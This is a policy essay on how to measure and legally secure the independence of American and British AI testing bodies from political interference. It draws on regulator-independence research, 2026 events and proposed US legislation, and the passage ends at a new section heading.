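In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) built the best-known index of formal independence for regulators. It runs from 0 to 1 and covers the status of the agency's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its own money and organisation, and the powers it has been given. Long fixed terms of office and income from fees instead of government grants raise the score. Gilardi scored 33 regulators in seven Western European countries and five sectors. The Belgian and Italian electricity regulators got 0.75, and sectors that a ministry regulated directly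 got 0. Gilardi (2005) extended the work to 17 countries and seven sectors.

He found that governments gave the most independence to regulators of markets such as electricity and telecommunications, and less to food safety and environmental agencies. Private investors might stay away from a newly opened market if they expected ministers to favour the old state monopoly, and an independent regulator reassures them.

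The American and British AI testing bodies would probably both score near zero, because neither has its own law protecting its head or budget. The index measures independence from politicians in general, so it also can't show a change in who controls a body. The British institute's score would have hardly changed when the prime minister moved it from one department to another.

To gauge central banks' actual independence, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, counted how often the banks changed governors. They studied up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 and also scored each bank's legal independence on 16 points. They reasoned that a government that often replaces the governor has many chances to choose someone obedient. Since elections usually come at least four years apart, they thought independence would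 suffer seriously if governors changed more than 0.2 to 0.25 times a year, which means they stayed less than four or five years on average.

Argentina shows why a second measure was useful. Its law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, and its legal score for the 1980s was above the median. But by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed, and governors lasted about 13 months on average. Across all the countries, legal independence and turnover had almost no correlation.

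Low turnover is harder to interpret, because a governor who defers to the government may also stay for a long time. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Britain. Governors of the Bank of England served about ten years on average, yet the Treasury had the final say on interest rates until 1997.

The main evidence that turnover measured something real was its correlation with higher inflation in developing countries, where legal independence had no clear relationship to inflation. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) tested the correlation on a larger sample that included the 1990s. After controlling for other influences on inflation, it often found no significant relationship with turnover, and where it did, the result depended on including countries with very high inflation.

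*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared regulators' legal independence with their independence in practice. Its indicators of independence in practice included how often people moved between the regulator and politics, how often the regulator and politicians were in contact, how much politicians influenced the budget, and whether appointments were partisan. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes the measure and plots the results for 16 regulators of finance, telecommunications and competition in ten European countries.

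He concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The German finance regulator and the Swedish competition authority seemed freer in practice than on paper. The Swedish finance regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator had strong legal protection, but it did not appear to help them much. Across all 16 regulators, formal independence explained only about 5% of the variation in actual independence.

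Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, took a more favourable view of the law. They studied the careers of 321 heads of 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries and combined two measures of political pressure. The first was the turnover rate of agency heads. The second, which they called political vulnerability, was the share of changes of government that were followed by a new agency head within six months. If an agency's heads serve for two, three and four years, the average is three years and the turnover rate is 0.33 a year. If the government changes four times and the agency gets a new head within six months of one of those changes, its vulnerability is 0.25.

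Regulators with more legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The strength of the rule of law mattered much more. To make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have had to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample.

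### Why the studies disagree

Maggetti's conclusion and Hanretty and Koop's can both be true. Legal protection could make regulators freer on average, even though some are free without it and others don't benefit from it.

Sixteen regulators are also too few to detect a moderate effect. The best-fitting straight line through Maggetti's data slopes upwards, but its margin of error includes both no effect and a strong one.

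Hanretty and Koop had more data and could allow for differences between countries. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence in their sample was only 0.03, but an effect of the law appeared once they took account of the rule of law and of how many parties had to agree before a government could act. German regulators, for example, have low formal scores and Italian ones have high scores. If German ministers are also more inclined than Italian ones to respect a regulator's independence without a statute requiring it, a simple comparison will make statutes seem to have no effect.

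Their result has its own weaknesses. The effect of formal independence fell just short of statistical significance when they counted changes of agency head within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six. They also had to assume that long service meant independence and not deference. They found no sign of deference among the executives who had served at least 12 years, but only 26 had served that long.

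Measures like these can raise a suspicion that an AI testing body is politically dependent, but they can't show who is in charge of it. The American centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, a far higher rate than the one that worried Cukierman and colleagues. That suggests its director depends on politicians, but it doesn't show whether those politicians are in the Commerce Department or the White House. In Britain, Henry de Zoete became director within weeks of Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister. Hanretty and Koop's method would count that as a sign of political dependence, even though the institute had only an interim director and needed a new one anyway.

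### Six means of control, three questions each

To find out who controls a particular body, an outsider can ask, for each means of control, who last used it, against whose wishes, and what record shows this.

1. List every authority that might be in charge. Besides the ministry, this usually means the head of government's office, the security agencies and anyone who provides money or staff. For a body that relies on voluntary access to models, it should also include foreign governments, since Washington apparently kept new models from the British testers for 17 days in 2026. Where the real owner may be secret, as in China, the list has to start with personnel records and addresses.
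2. Find the latest use of each means of control, with a name and a date. Old examples lose their value quickly, because a new minister or prime minister can change who gets obeyed.
3. Look for evidence that another authority wanted something different at the time. If the latest use was routine, go back to the last one that somebody might have resisted.
4. Grade the evidence. An entry is documented if an official paper or a named official's public statement supports it, and reported if it rests on press accounts. Otherwise it is unknown. Ten newspapers that repeat one anonymous official still amount to one report.
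5. Keep the six answers separate, because averaging them would hide a split between two authorities.

A power that nobody has used is difficult to classify. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), which is about AI companies, argues that an authority to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. Its preferred measure is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. On Weingast and Moran's view, however, an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. An unused power may therefore be either decisive or worthless, so the right entry for it is "unknown".

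A ministry can test its control of an evaluation body by asking for the complete results of one evaluation within a few days, including any that the testers had planned to leave out of the summary. If the results arrive only after another office has approved their release, the ministry's access to them depends on that office.

### How strong each record is

| Record | What it can establish | Strength | How it can mislead |
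|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment papers | Who signed, and when | Strong for formal control, moderate for actual control | The signatory may have accepted someone else's choice |
| Budget lines | Who pays, and whether the money is permanent | Strong for money, weak for everything else | Borrowed staff and equipment may not appear |
| Staff assignments | Who employs an official and who decides the next post | Strong if the terms are public | A loan and a transfer look alike from outside |
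| Written agreements | Who may give orders, see results or block a report | Strong if they include a rule for settling disputes | Officials may ignore them |
| Lists of who receives drafts | Who learns of results first and who can ask for changes | Very strong, but seldom public | A copy sent as a courtesy looks like a request for approval |
| Deleted web pages | What someone removed, and roughly when | Strong that something changed, weak on who ordered it | Offices also tidy their websites |
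| Gaps in publication | When reports stopped | Weak alone | Staff shortages and secrecy rules also cause gaps |

Who appoints a body's head is a less reliable guide to who controls it than people usually assume. When Hanretty and Koop tested which legal provisions belonged in a measure of formal independence, they dropped the question of who appoints the agency's head because the answers didn't fit with the rest. Provisions on fixed terms and on holding other public offices fitted better. So for a testing body, it may be more useful to find out how long the director is protected from dismissal than who appointed them.

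Drafts are the best record because they can show a disagreement in progress. Suppose the testers' draft calls a model's safeguards "inadequate". The ministry leaves the word alone, but the prime minister's office changes it to "developing", which appears in the published report. An outsider with all the dated versions can see that the prime minister's office got its way on a point that both offices had read. Without the drafts, "developing" would look like the testers' own judgement.

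Weak records are more useful when their dates line up. The removal of a web page on a Tuesday could be routine maintenance, but that is a poor explanation if a minister's diary shows a meeting on Monday with the company the page described, and the company removes the same information from its own website on Wednesday. Web archives preserve the old wording and narrow down the date of the change.

Officials who talk to reporters about a dispute usually have a stake in it. A routine record made before anyone expected a dispute, such as a travel claim or a meeting attendance list, is often more reliable.

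### The American and British bodies compared

The table applies the procedure to the American testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute, as of early December 2026. For each means of control, it gives the latest use that somebody might have resisted or, if there was none, the latest routine use.

| Means of control | American centre: who used it | Against whose wish | British institute: who used it | Against whose wish |
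|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | White House removed the director, April 2026 (reported) | Unknown | Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair, September 2026 (documented) | Unknown |
| Money | Congress provides $10 million a year (reported) | Unknown | Chancellor promised another £120 million, October 2026 (documented) | Unknown |
| Choice of tasks | Commerce secretary issued a list of duties, June 2025 (documented) | Unknown | AI minister announced work on containing AI agents, October 2026 (documented) | Unknown |
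| Assignment of staff | White House planned to move three senior officials, October 2026 (reported) | Unknown | Prime minister moved the whole institute to the Cabinet Office, July 2026 (documented) | The institute's chair, who criticised the reorganisation (documented) |
| Access to information | A White House office asked staff to report to it, by November 2026 (reported) | Unknown | Prime minister received test results before the public, December 2026 (reported) | Unknown |
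| Permission to publish | Administration officials, among them the National Cyber Director, halted public assessments, June 2026 (reported) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If the press accounts are right, the White House or officials close to it used, or prepared to use, four of the six means of control over the American centre in 2026. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Commerce Department objected to any of it, and Lutnick himself reportedly invited two of the officials in. The table is therefore much stronger evidence that the White House was involved than that it overruled Commerce.

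If a Commerce memo from May showed that Lutnick's office wanted the next model assessment published in June, the halt would be a clear case of a supervising ministry losing to another authority. If the memo instead showed that the office had asked the White House to stop the assessments, the halt would be evidence of Commerce's own control. The centre published an assessment on 1 May, which suggests that its staff wanted to continue, but the secretary may not have shared their view.

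The British column contains the only documented disagreement. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, publicly criticised Burnham's reorganisation, but it went ahead. This shows that the prime minister could decide where the institute belonged against its chair's advice. It doesn't show a gap between formal and actual control, because British prime ministers have the right to reorganise departments. Hogarth's criticism also came after the event, so it is weaker evidence than an objection recorded beforehand.

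More of the British entries are documented, mainly because British ministers announced what they were doing. Both entries for permission to publish are unknown.

### False alarms

Some routine practices, such as government offices reading each other's drafts, leave the same evidence as a takeover. In the United States, federal agencies normally send their congressional testimony to the president's budget office before they deliver it, so White House edits to that testimony would be unremarkable. The test is whether the office that wrote the draft can go ahead without accepting the comments. If the testing body has ever published something over another office's written objection, that office was probably being consulted, not obeyed.

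A vacancy can also slow a body down without anyone ordering it to stop. An acting director may put off a controversial report because the next director might not want it, and a team that has lost its best testers will publish less. The order of events often shows whether a vacancy caused a slowdown. The American centre's assessments reportedly stopped in June, and its director resigned in July, so the vacancy can't explain why they stopped, though it might help explain why they hadn't resumed by December.

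Lawful secrecy is harder to rule out, since the reasons for withholding a report may themselves be secret. An outsider can still check what else the body has stopped publishing. Secrecy is a plausible reason if the body stops publishing instructions for reproducing attacks but still releases general scores. If it also withholds a favourable result about a harmless model, somebody probably has another motive. A real secrecy decision should also be made by someone with the legal power to do so, which an adviser who phones to say that a report is "too sensitive" may not have.

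The supervising ministry may also have chosen not to intervene. Hanretty and Koop note that laws in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad powers for unforeseen emergencies, which nobody expects them to use regularly. A minister who hasn't given an order in five years may be following that custom, or may have learned that nobody would obey. An outsider can tell which is true only when the minister tries to reverse a decision. If Lutnick ordered the American centre to publish an assessment and its staff asked the White House whether to obey, he would have lost control of the centre.

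## Legal rules that give a supervisor real control

To give the commerce secretary real control of the American testing centre, Congress would have to change who can dismiss the centre's director, withhold its money, take away its staff or stop its reports. It could give some of these powers to the secretary alone and leave some decisions to the testers. Officials can evade any such rule, but a good rule makes evasion easy to see.

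### A statute that names the body

A statute that names an evaluation body, its tasks and its superior mainly protects the legislature's choice of tasks. A minister then needs the legislature's consent to change those tasks or close the body.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites, started in 2011 as part of another safety agency, with no separate legal status. The Energy Act 2013 made it a public corporation, so ministers could no longer abolish it through an administrative reorganisation. The Act also gave it five purposes, including nuclear safety and security, and defined what ministers may order it to do.

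A government can still take away a body's work and staff without abolishing it. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the US Agency for International Development's programmes, dismissed most of its staff and moved the remaining work to the State Department, although the 1998 law in which Congress recognised the agency was still in force. A government can also give a body's most important task to somebody else, as Trump's June 2026 order did with the classified AI benchmark. A stronger statute would therefore set a minimum level of work and state that only the named superior may give the body orders.

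### Fixed terms and limits on dismissal

If a director has a five-year term and the minister can end it early only for misconduct or incapacity, the director can refuse to suppress a report without losing the job. But this protects the director from the supervising ministry as well as from everyone else. Lawmakers who mainly want to stop other offices from interfering could let only the minister dismiss the director and require written reasons for a dismissal.

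Such limits on removal are now less secure in the United States. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By law, he could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this restriction was unconstitutional. The FTC makes binding rules, judges companies in its own hearings and sues them in court. The Court considered all of this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, and concluded that he must be able to remove the commissioners at will.

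On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that the Court upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. A new AI testing body couldn't make that argument because it would have no such history.

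The law on removing the testing centre's director is less settled than the law on removing an FTC commissioner. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court didn't explicitly decide whether the president can directly remove officials whom a department head appoints. In two older cases, it had let Congress restrict the removal of some such officials. A law that allowed only the commerce secretary to dismiss the director, and only for good cause, might therefore survive. But the president could still tell the secretary to find a cause, and dismiss a secretary who refused.

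A body that only tests models may also have a better claim to protection than one that regulates companies. The Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter* that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But that contrast comes from an earlier case about work that helps Congress, whereas the testing centre belongs to an executive department. If Congress let the centre license or punish companies, its director's claim would be even weaker.

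Civil service law protects many federal employees from arbitrary dismissal, so the testers are mostly in a different legal position from their director. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that Trump has invoked his constitutional powers to dismiss hundreds of civil servants outside the procedures in that law. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals accepted this argument in a case brought by two former immigration judges. The full federal appeals court for such cases was due to hear their appeal in the autumn. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, said in the ABA Journal that the language in *Slaughter* was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, though other precedents protect them.

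At least one judge has since ruled the other way. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge* that Jesse Furman, a federal district judge in New York, said in October that accepting the administration's argument would upset the balance of the constitutional system. Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, argues that this ruling and a second one matter for career workers who received similar dismissal letters. He represents such workers, so he has an interest in that reading. Until the higher courts decide, a tester dismissed by the White House would have a reasonable case but might wait years for an answer.

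A rule that requires only notice and reasons interferes less with the president's power, but the president may ignore it. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, a watchdog inside a department. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later found that Trump had broken the law but didn't reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

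A government can also get around a fixed term by leaving the post vacant. A law could set a deadline for each new appointment and let the deputy take over with full protection if the minister missed the deadline.

### A separate budget line

The legislature can give an evaluation body its own budget line, so that the ministry or the president's office can't quietly spend the money on something else. The protection depends on the wording. For 2026 Congress gave the American centre "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is a maximum, so Commerce could spend only $6 million on the centre and still comply. "Not less than $10 million" would give the centre a minimum it could insist on.

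A minimum budget doesn't determine when the money arrives. The president's budget office releases most American appropriations in instalments, and an institute that gets most of its money in the last month of the year can't use it to hire people earlier. Another office can also offer the institute computers or staff that never appear in its budget. The law could require all outside help to go through the supervising ministry and appear in the institute's accounts.

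### Directions in writing

A rule requiring directions to be written and published makes it harder for an office without legal authority to give them. The rule could cover directions about tasks, staff, publication, or all three.

British government departments already use a version of this rule for spending. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for its money. If a minister proposes spending that the officer considers unlawful, improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer asks for a written direction to proceed. If the minister gives one, the officer must obey. The direction goes to the government's auditor, and the department normally publishes it. In 2015 the Cabinet Office's accounting officer objected to paying £3 million to the charity Kids Company. Two ministers directed him to pay, and the letters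 left little doubt that the decision was theirs. The charity closed that August.

This rule would rarely help Britain's AI Security Institute, because cancelling an embarrassing test usually saves money. The Energy Act's rules for the ONR are closer to what a testing institute needs. Ministers can direct the ONR's work in general, but they can't tell it how to use its regulatory powers in a particular case unless national security is at stake. They normally have to put a direction before Parliament, though they can withhold it on security grounds.

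Under a similar rule, the commerce secretary could tell the American centre to spend more time on cyberattacks, but not to give a particular company's model a better score. The reported order to stop publishing assessments would have needed the signature of the secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the centre's staff could have ignored a phone call from the White House. The requirement would have protected Lutnick's authority if he disagreed with the order, and made him responsible for it if he agreed.

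The obvious way to get around the rule is to hint. If an adviser mentions over lunch that a report would be "unhelpful", that may be enough to influence an ambitious director. A law can protect directors who ignore such hints, but it can't make them want to ignore them. The security exception is a bigger loophole for AI testing than for most government work, because almost any finding about hacking or weapons can fall within it. The law could at least require ministers to tell the legislature each year how many secret directions they gave.

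### A duty to publish

A duty to publish takes the decision to release a report away from anyone who would rather withhold it. British law on official statistics is a useful model. It lets ministers see some figures before publication, generally no more than 24 hours ahead, and bars them from using that access to change the figures or the release date. The Office for National Statistics went further in 2017 and stopped giving ministers early access to its figures.

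A testing institute would need more exceptions than a statistics agency, because its reports could help someone attack a power station. The law might require the institute to publish a report within 60 days of each test and let a named official remove only trade secrets, classified information and instructions for an attack. The official could also delay the description of a flaw for 30 days at a time while the company repaired it. The institute would still publish the model's overall score on time, along with a notice that part of the report was missing.

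Officials can evade a duty like this by never finishing the report, so the deadline should run from the last day of testing. They can also avoid the test itself. A public register that listed each test before anyone knew the results would show when an institute had started a test and abandoned it. Tests of unreleased models could go on a sealed register until the models came out.

### Agreements between two superiors

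When two authorities share a body, a written agreement can settle who chooses its tasks, who sees its results and who makes the final decision on publication. Such an agreement is most useful when it covers how to resolve disagreements. British law requires the two regulators that supervise banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to have a written memorandum on how they coordinate. It also lets the PRA stop certain FCA actions that might threaten financial stability, so both regulators know in advance when the PRA can overrule the FCA.

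For a testing institute, the most important clause is the one that sets what happens if nobody decides. Under the 1989 agreement between NIST and the National Security Agency, NIST had to wait while a dispute continued, so the NSA could hold it up by prolonging the argument. An agreement could instead let the institute publish after ten days unless the security agency named the passages it objected to and gave a reason.

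Agreements between officials are easy to ignore because usually neither side can take the other to court. Putting the main terms in a statute would help. Publishing them would also help, because companies and legislators could then complain when one side broke them.

### Rules on borrowed staff

Borrowed staff may answer to the office that will decide their next job. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice found that Austria's data protection commission wasn't independent enough, even though the law protected its members from instructions. A government superior still supervised the official who ran the commission day to day, and its office staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, the chancellor's department. The Court didn't require proof that anyone had given an improper order.

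An institute can reduce this problem by writing the performance reviews of employees it borrows and by getting their home agency to agree not to recall them during a test. For staff the institute lends out, the rule could require the director's consent, a return date and a public notice. Under American law, the White House Office must reimburse an agency when it borrows an employee for more than 180 days in a year. That law doesn't apply to the offices of Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, where three of the centre's officials were reportedly going to move, because those offices are separate from the White House Office.

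No rule on staff loans would stop another office from hiring the officials outright. An institute that pays badly and has an uncertain future will lose them regardless of the law.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Two American proposals from 2026 would write some of these rules into law. The one further along in Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call reported that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, but the centre still had no statute in early December. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

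The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the House Science Committee considered, would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The secretary would act through the under secretary for standards, who also directs NIST. This makes the line of command clear, but the bill doesn't forbid anyone else from giving the centre orders.

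The secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months of the bill's enactment. The director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, and the bill sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. The Senate would not have to confirm the director, although the Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can require confirmation even for lower officials. Requiring confirmation would make it harder for a president to replace a director on a whim, but it could also leave the post empty for longer.

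The bill is stronger on the centre's tasks. It would require the centre to evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries, and would let it make voluntary agreements with companies for classified tests as well as the unclassified ones it leads now. The president could still assign the main classified benchmark to other agencies, but he could no longer cite the centre's mandate as a reason.

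Two clauses would require the director to consult Kratsios's office, several departments and the intelligence agencies, and require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. They would also let the director send assessments directly to Kratsios's office and the National Security Council. This would give the centre more influence, but it would also let the director lawfully bypass the commerce secretary and go straight to the White House. Requiring the director to copy the secretary into everything would fix this with almost no drawback.

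Publication would be optional, since the director "may" release an evaluation. The director would have to follow NIST's internal review procedures, but only as far as the director thought practicable. Because the law would give the director this choice, another office that wanted to prevent publication would need the director's cooperation, which a director without protection from dismissal might well give.

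Companies would also have a veto, because the centre couldn't publish information a company had given it without that company's consent. No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. If a developer lends the centre an unreleased model and the testers find that it can design a dangerous virus, the developer might argue that the result reveals information it provided, because the bill doesn't clearly separate what a company supplies from what the testers discover. A sentence stating that test results belong to the centre would remove much of the doubt.

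The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Even the full $20 million is less than a quarter of what the British institute gets. The whole section would expire five years after becoming law, so if the president signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, nine months before the end of fiscal year 2032.

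Obernolte called the amount insufficient. According to Roll Call, he proposed one amendment to provide $100 million a year and another to lift the centre's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts, then withdrew both. The committee's chairman also supported more money but didn't want to endanger the bill. Transformer reported that a House procedural rule capped the figure at $20 million.

Under the committee's text of the bill, the secretary "may" study whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another Commerce agency or into an agency of its own within the department. The secretary would have to send the results of any such study to Congress within 30 days. Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study, but it is optional, so a secretary who preferred the present arrangement could decline to do it.

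### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the second proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June 2026. Transformer reported that it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws, and that its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as a discussion draft in November.

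The draft would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. The move would eliminate a layer of management between the centre and the secretary. It might also separate the centre from NIST's scientific review procedures, which give a director a respectable reason to refuse changes to a report.

The centre would also license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The largest developers would have to hire one, but wouldn't have to follow its advice. A similar bill, the FRONTIER AI Act of July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

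Licensing would give companies a reason to take the centre seriously, and private auditors could keep working if somebody silenced the centre's own testers. But whoever controlled the centre could threaten an auditor's licence. Licensing is also much closer than testing to the executive power that the Supreme Court described in *Slaughter*, so the president could probably remove the centre's director more easily if it issued licences.

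### The bills against the events of 2026

The table compares the two proposals with what reportedly happened to the centre in 2026. Its information on the Great American AI Act comes from accounts by Transformer and by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Reported event | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | A rule aimed at the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House removes the director after four days | Wouldn't prevent it | No protection mentioned | Only the secretary may dismiss, with written reasons |
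| Secretary invites two White House officials to co-manage | Wouldn't prevent it, but Commerce would report to Congress on its consultations | No rule mentioned | Only the named superior may give orders |
| Officials halt public assessments | Wouldn't prevent it, though the director would have the legal choice | Private auditors might offer another source | Duty to publish by a deadline |
| Officials discuss Mythos without the centre's head | Might prevent it | More standing, but no seat mentioned | Required seat, with minutes |
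| White House plans to take three senior staff | Wouldn't prevent it | No rule mentioned | Director's consent and a return date |
| White House office asks staff to report informally | Wouldn't prevent it, and would let the director report to two White House bodies | No rule mentioned | Written requests, copied to the secretary |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would probably have helped most with the Mythos discussions, because it would have required the White House to include the centre's head in any formal process. Officials could have avoided this requirement by settling the matter informally by telephone.

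Neither proposal would have kept Collin Burns in his job or clearly prevented the halt in publication. Their sponsors mainly wanted to give a small office permanence and money. Transformer is probably right that a statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but that would not by itself make it harder to direct.

### A laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes another legal form, a federally funded research and development centre. The government pays for such a centre, but a university, company or non-profit runs it under a long-term contract, as the California Institute of Technology does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Commerce Department would sponsor the new laboratory, and the existing testing centre would help oversee it.

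The proposal is mainly about recruitment, because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum pay of most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. It would also change who controls the work. The laboratory's staff would work for the operator, so a White House office couldn't dismiss or transfer them. The proposal cites experts who found that the best sponsors set "the what", meaning the research objectives, and let the laboratory decide "the how". For example, Commerce could order a test of whether a model helps people make nerve gas and let the laboratory's chemists choose the questions.

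Commerce would have to show that no existing institution meets the need and that it has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The second condition helps protect against uninformed supervision, but it is harder to meet if the White House takes the department's best testers. Recent laboratories have taken about 18 months to set up. A small one might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Software Engineering Institute, a much larger laboratory of the same type, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

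A contract can also give the sponsor control, because the sponsor can refuse to renew it or reserve the right to approve publications. An operator with other government contracts may also avoid offending anyone important. The proposal acknowledges that closer oversight of the Energy Department's laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement. The laboratory would be better protected if its contract let it publish findings without approval and let Commerce end the contract early only for stated reasons.

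### Independence under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires each member country's enforcement authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them adequate money, staff and equipment. It doesn't forbid countries from putting these authorities inside a ministry. The EU's data protection law is stricter and also forbids its enforcement authorities from taking instructions from anyone. A court might therefore accept under the AI Act the kind of arrangement that was rejected in Austria under data protection law.

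The duty applies to national authorities and not to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the French president can't order the office to be lenient with a French company. But the commissioners can direct the office through the Commission's ordinary chain of command.

The AI Act gives the AI Office weaker protection from its own superiors than it gives national authorities. If the AI Office found a serious fault in an American model during trade talks with Washington, the commissioners might want to delay the announcement, and they could do so without breaching the Act's independence duty. A national regulator that delayed a similar finding for its government's convenience probably would breach that duty.

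### When the ministry promotes the industry

Giving the ministry more control could make an evaluation body's findings worse. Transformer points out that the Commerce Department's main mission is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with the centre's concern for safety. A secretary who is trying to persuade foreign governments to buy American AI may not want to announce that it gives away passwords. If the White House had less influence over the centre, the secretary would find it easier to withhold such a finding.

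According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State for this reason. Each has useful expertise but also its own interests. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the War Department wants models for military use, and the State Department has to keep allies happy. Moving the centre would change which findings are inconvenient for its parent department. Parliament faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Department for Work and Pensions became the ONR's sponsor, while the energy department promoted new reactors. This separation helped, but few governments have a department with no interest in AI.

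A better arrangement would give the ministry control of the organisation and the testers control of the results. The minister would propose the budget, appoint the director for a fixed term, set priorities and make sure staff obeyed the law. The testers would choose their methods, decide what the evidence showed and write the report. A minister who thought they were wrong could ask for a second test or publish a reply alongside the report, but couldn't change the results.

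This might even leave the minister better informed, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. It also deals with the reasonable worry that testers make mistakes, because readers would see both the finding and the minister's objection.

The minister could still influence the results by choosing what to test. The law could limit this by letting the testers choose part of the programme. If an institute runs 100 tests a year and chooses 20 of them itself, a minister can't protect a favourite company by leaving its model off the list. The minister could respond by cutting the budget until the institute could afford only 40 tests, of which it would choose eight. A budget set for several years would make that harder.

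In the United States, rules about procedure are probably legally safer than rules about dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general procedural rules for agencies. A president who can remove the centre's director might still have to obey a law that requires publication within 60 days. A court could object to a law that forbade the president to give any instruction about a finding, because *Slaughter* rests on the president's control of executive officials. Congress could reduce that risk by instead requiring the centre to publish the testers' original finding and any change a superior ordered.

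## Scrutiny from outside the chain of command

Rules like these work only if somebody notices when an official breaks them. The supervising ministry is well placed to notice but may not want to tell anyone. A minister who publicly says that the prime minister's office has taken over an evaluation body admits weakness and accuses someone who can dismiss them. A minister who gave up control willingly has even less reason to mention it. A ministry that doesn't see full test results may not know what it has lost.

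A case from another part of the Commerce Department shows how an internal document can reveal such a loss. In February 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, dismissed about 800 probationary employees. NOAA's acting head, who had the formal authority, signed the orders. According to Cusick (2025), in *House Dems*, House Democrats said that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had pressured her to sign. A questionnaire from NOAA's own civil rights office stated that she hadn't made the decision.

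### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways for legislators to oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, they inspect a sample of the agency's work for violations, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to detect violations, such as access to information and the right to sue, and then respond to complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols take up members' time on agencies that are behaving well, while answering a complaint helps someone who will be grateful.

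Fire-alarm oversight relies on outsiders to report problems, so it suits work whose results they can see. If a car safety agency stopped publishing crash tests, car buyers, insurers and manufacturers would all notice. Outsiders can't see when an official softens a secret finding about an AI model. The developer may have seen the original finding, but it benefits from the change. The testers know about the change, but they could lose their jobs, and perhaps face prosecution, for talking about classified work.

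Secret testing needs routine inspections. Suppose officials altered two of an institute's 40 secret reports last year. An inspector who compares ten randomly chosen reports with the testers' original drafts has a 44% chance of finding at least one altered report. Checking 20 raises the chance to 76%. Since officials can't predict which reports the inspector will choose, even a modest sample makes tampering risky. But the inspector needs access to the drafts, the expertise to understand them, and someone to report to other than the officials being inspected.

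### A testing centre that belonged to Huawei

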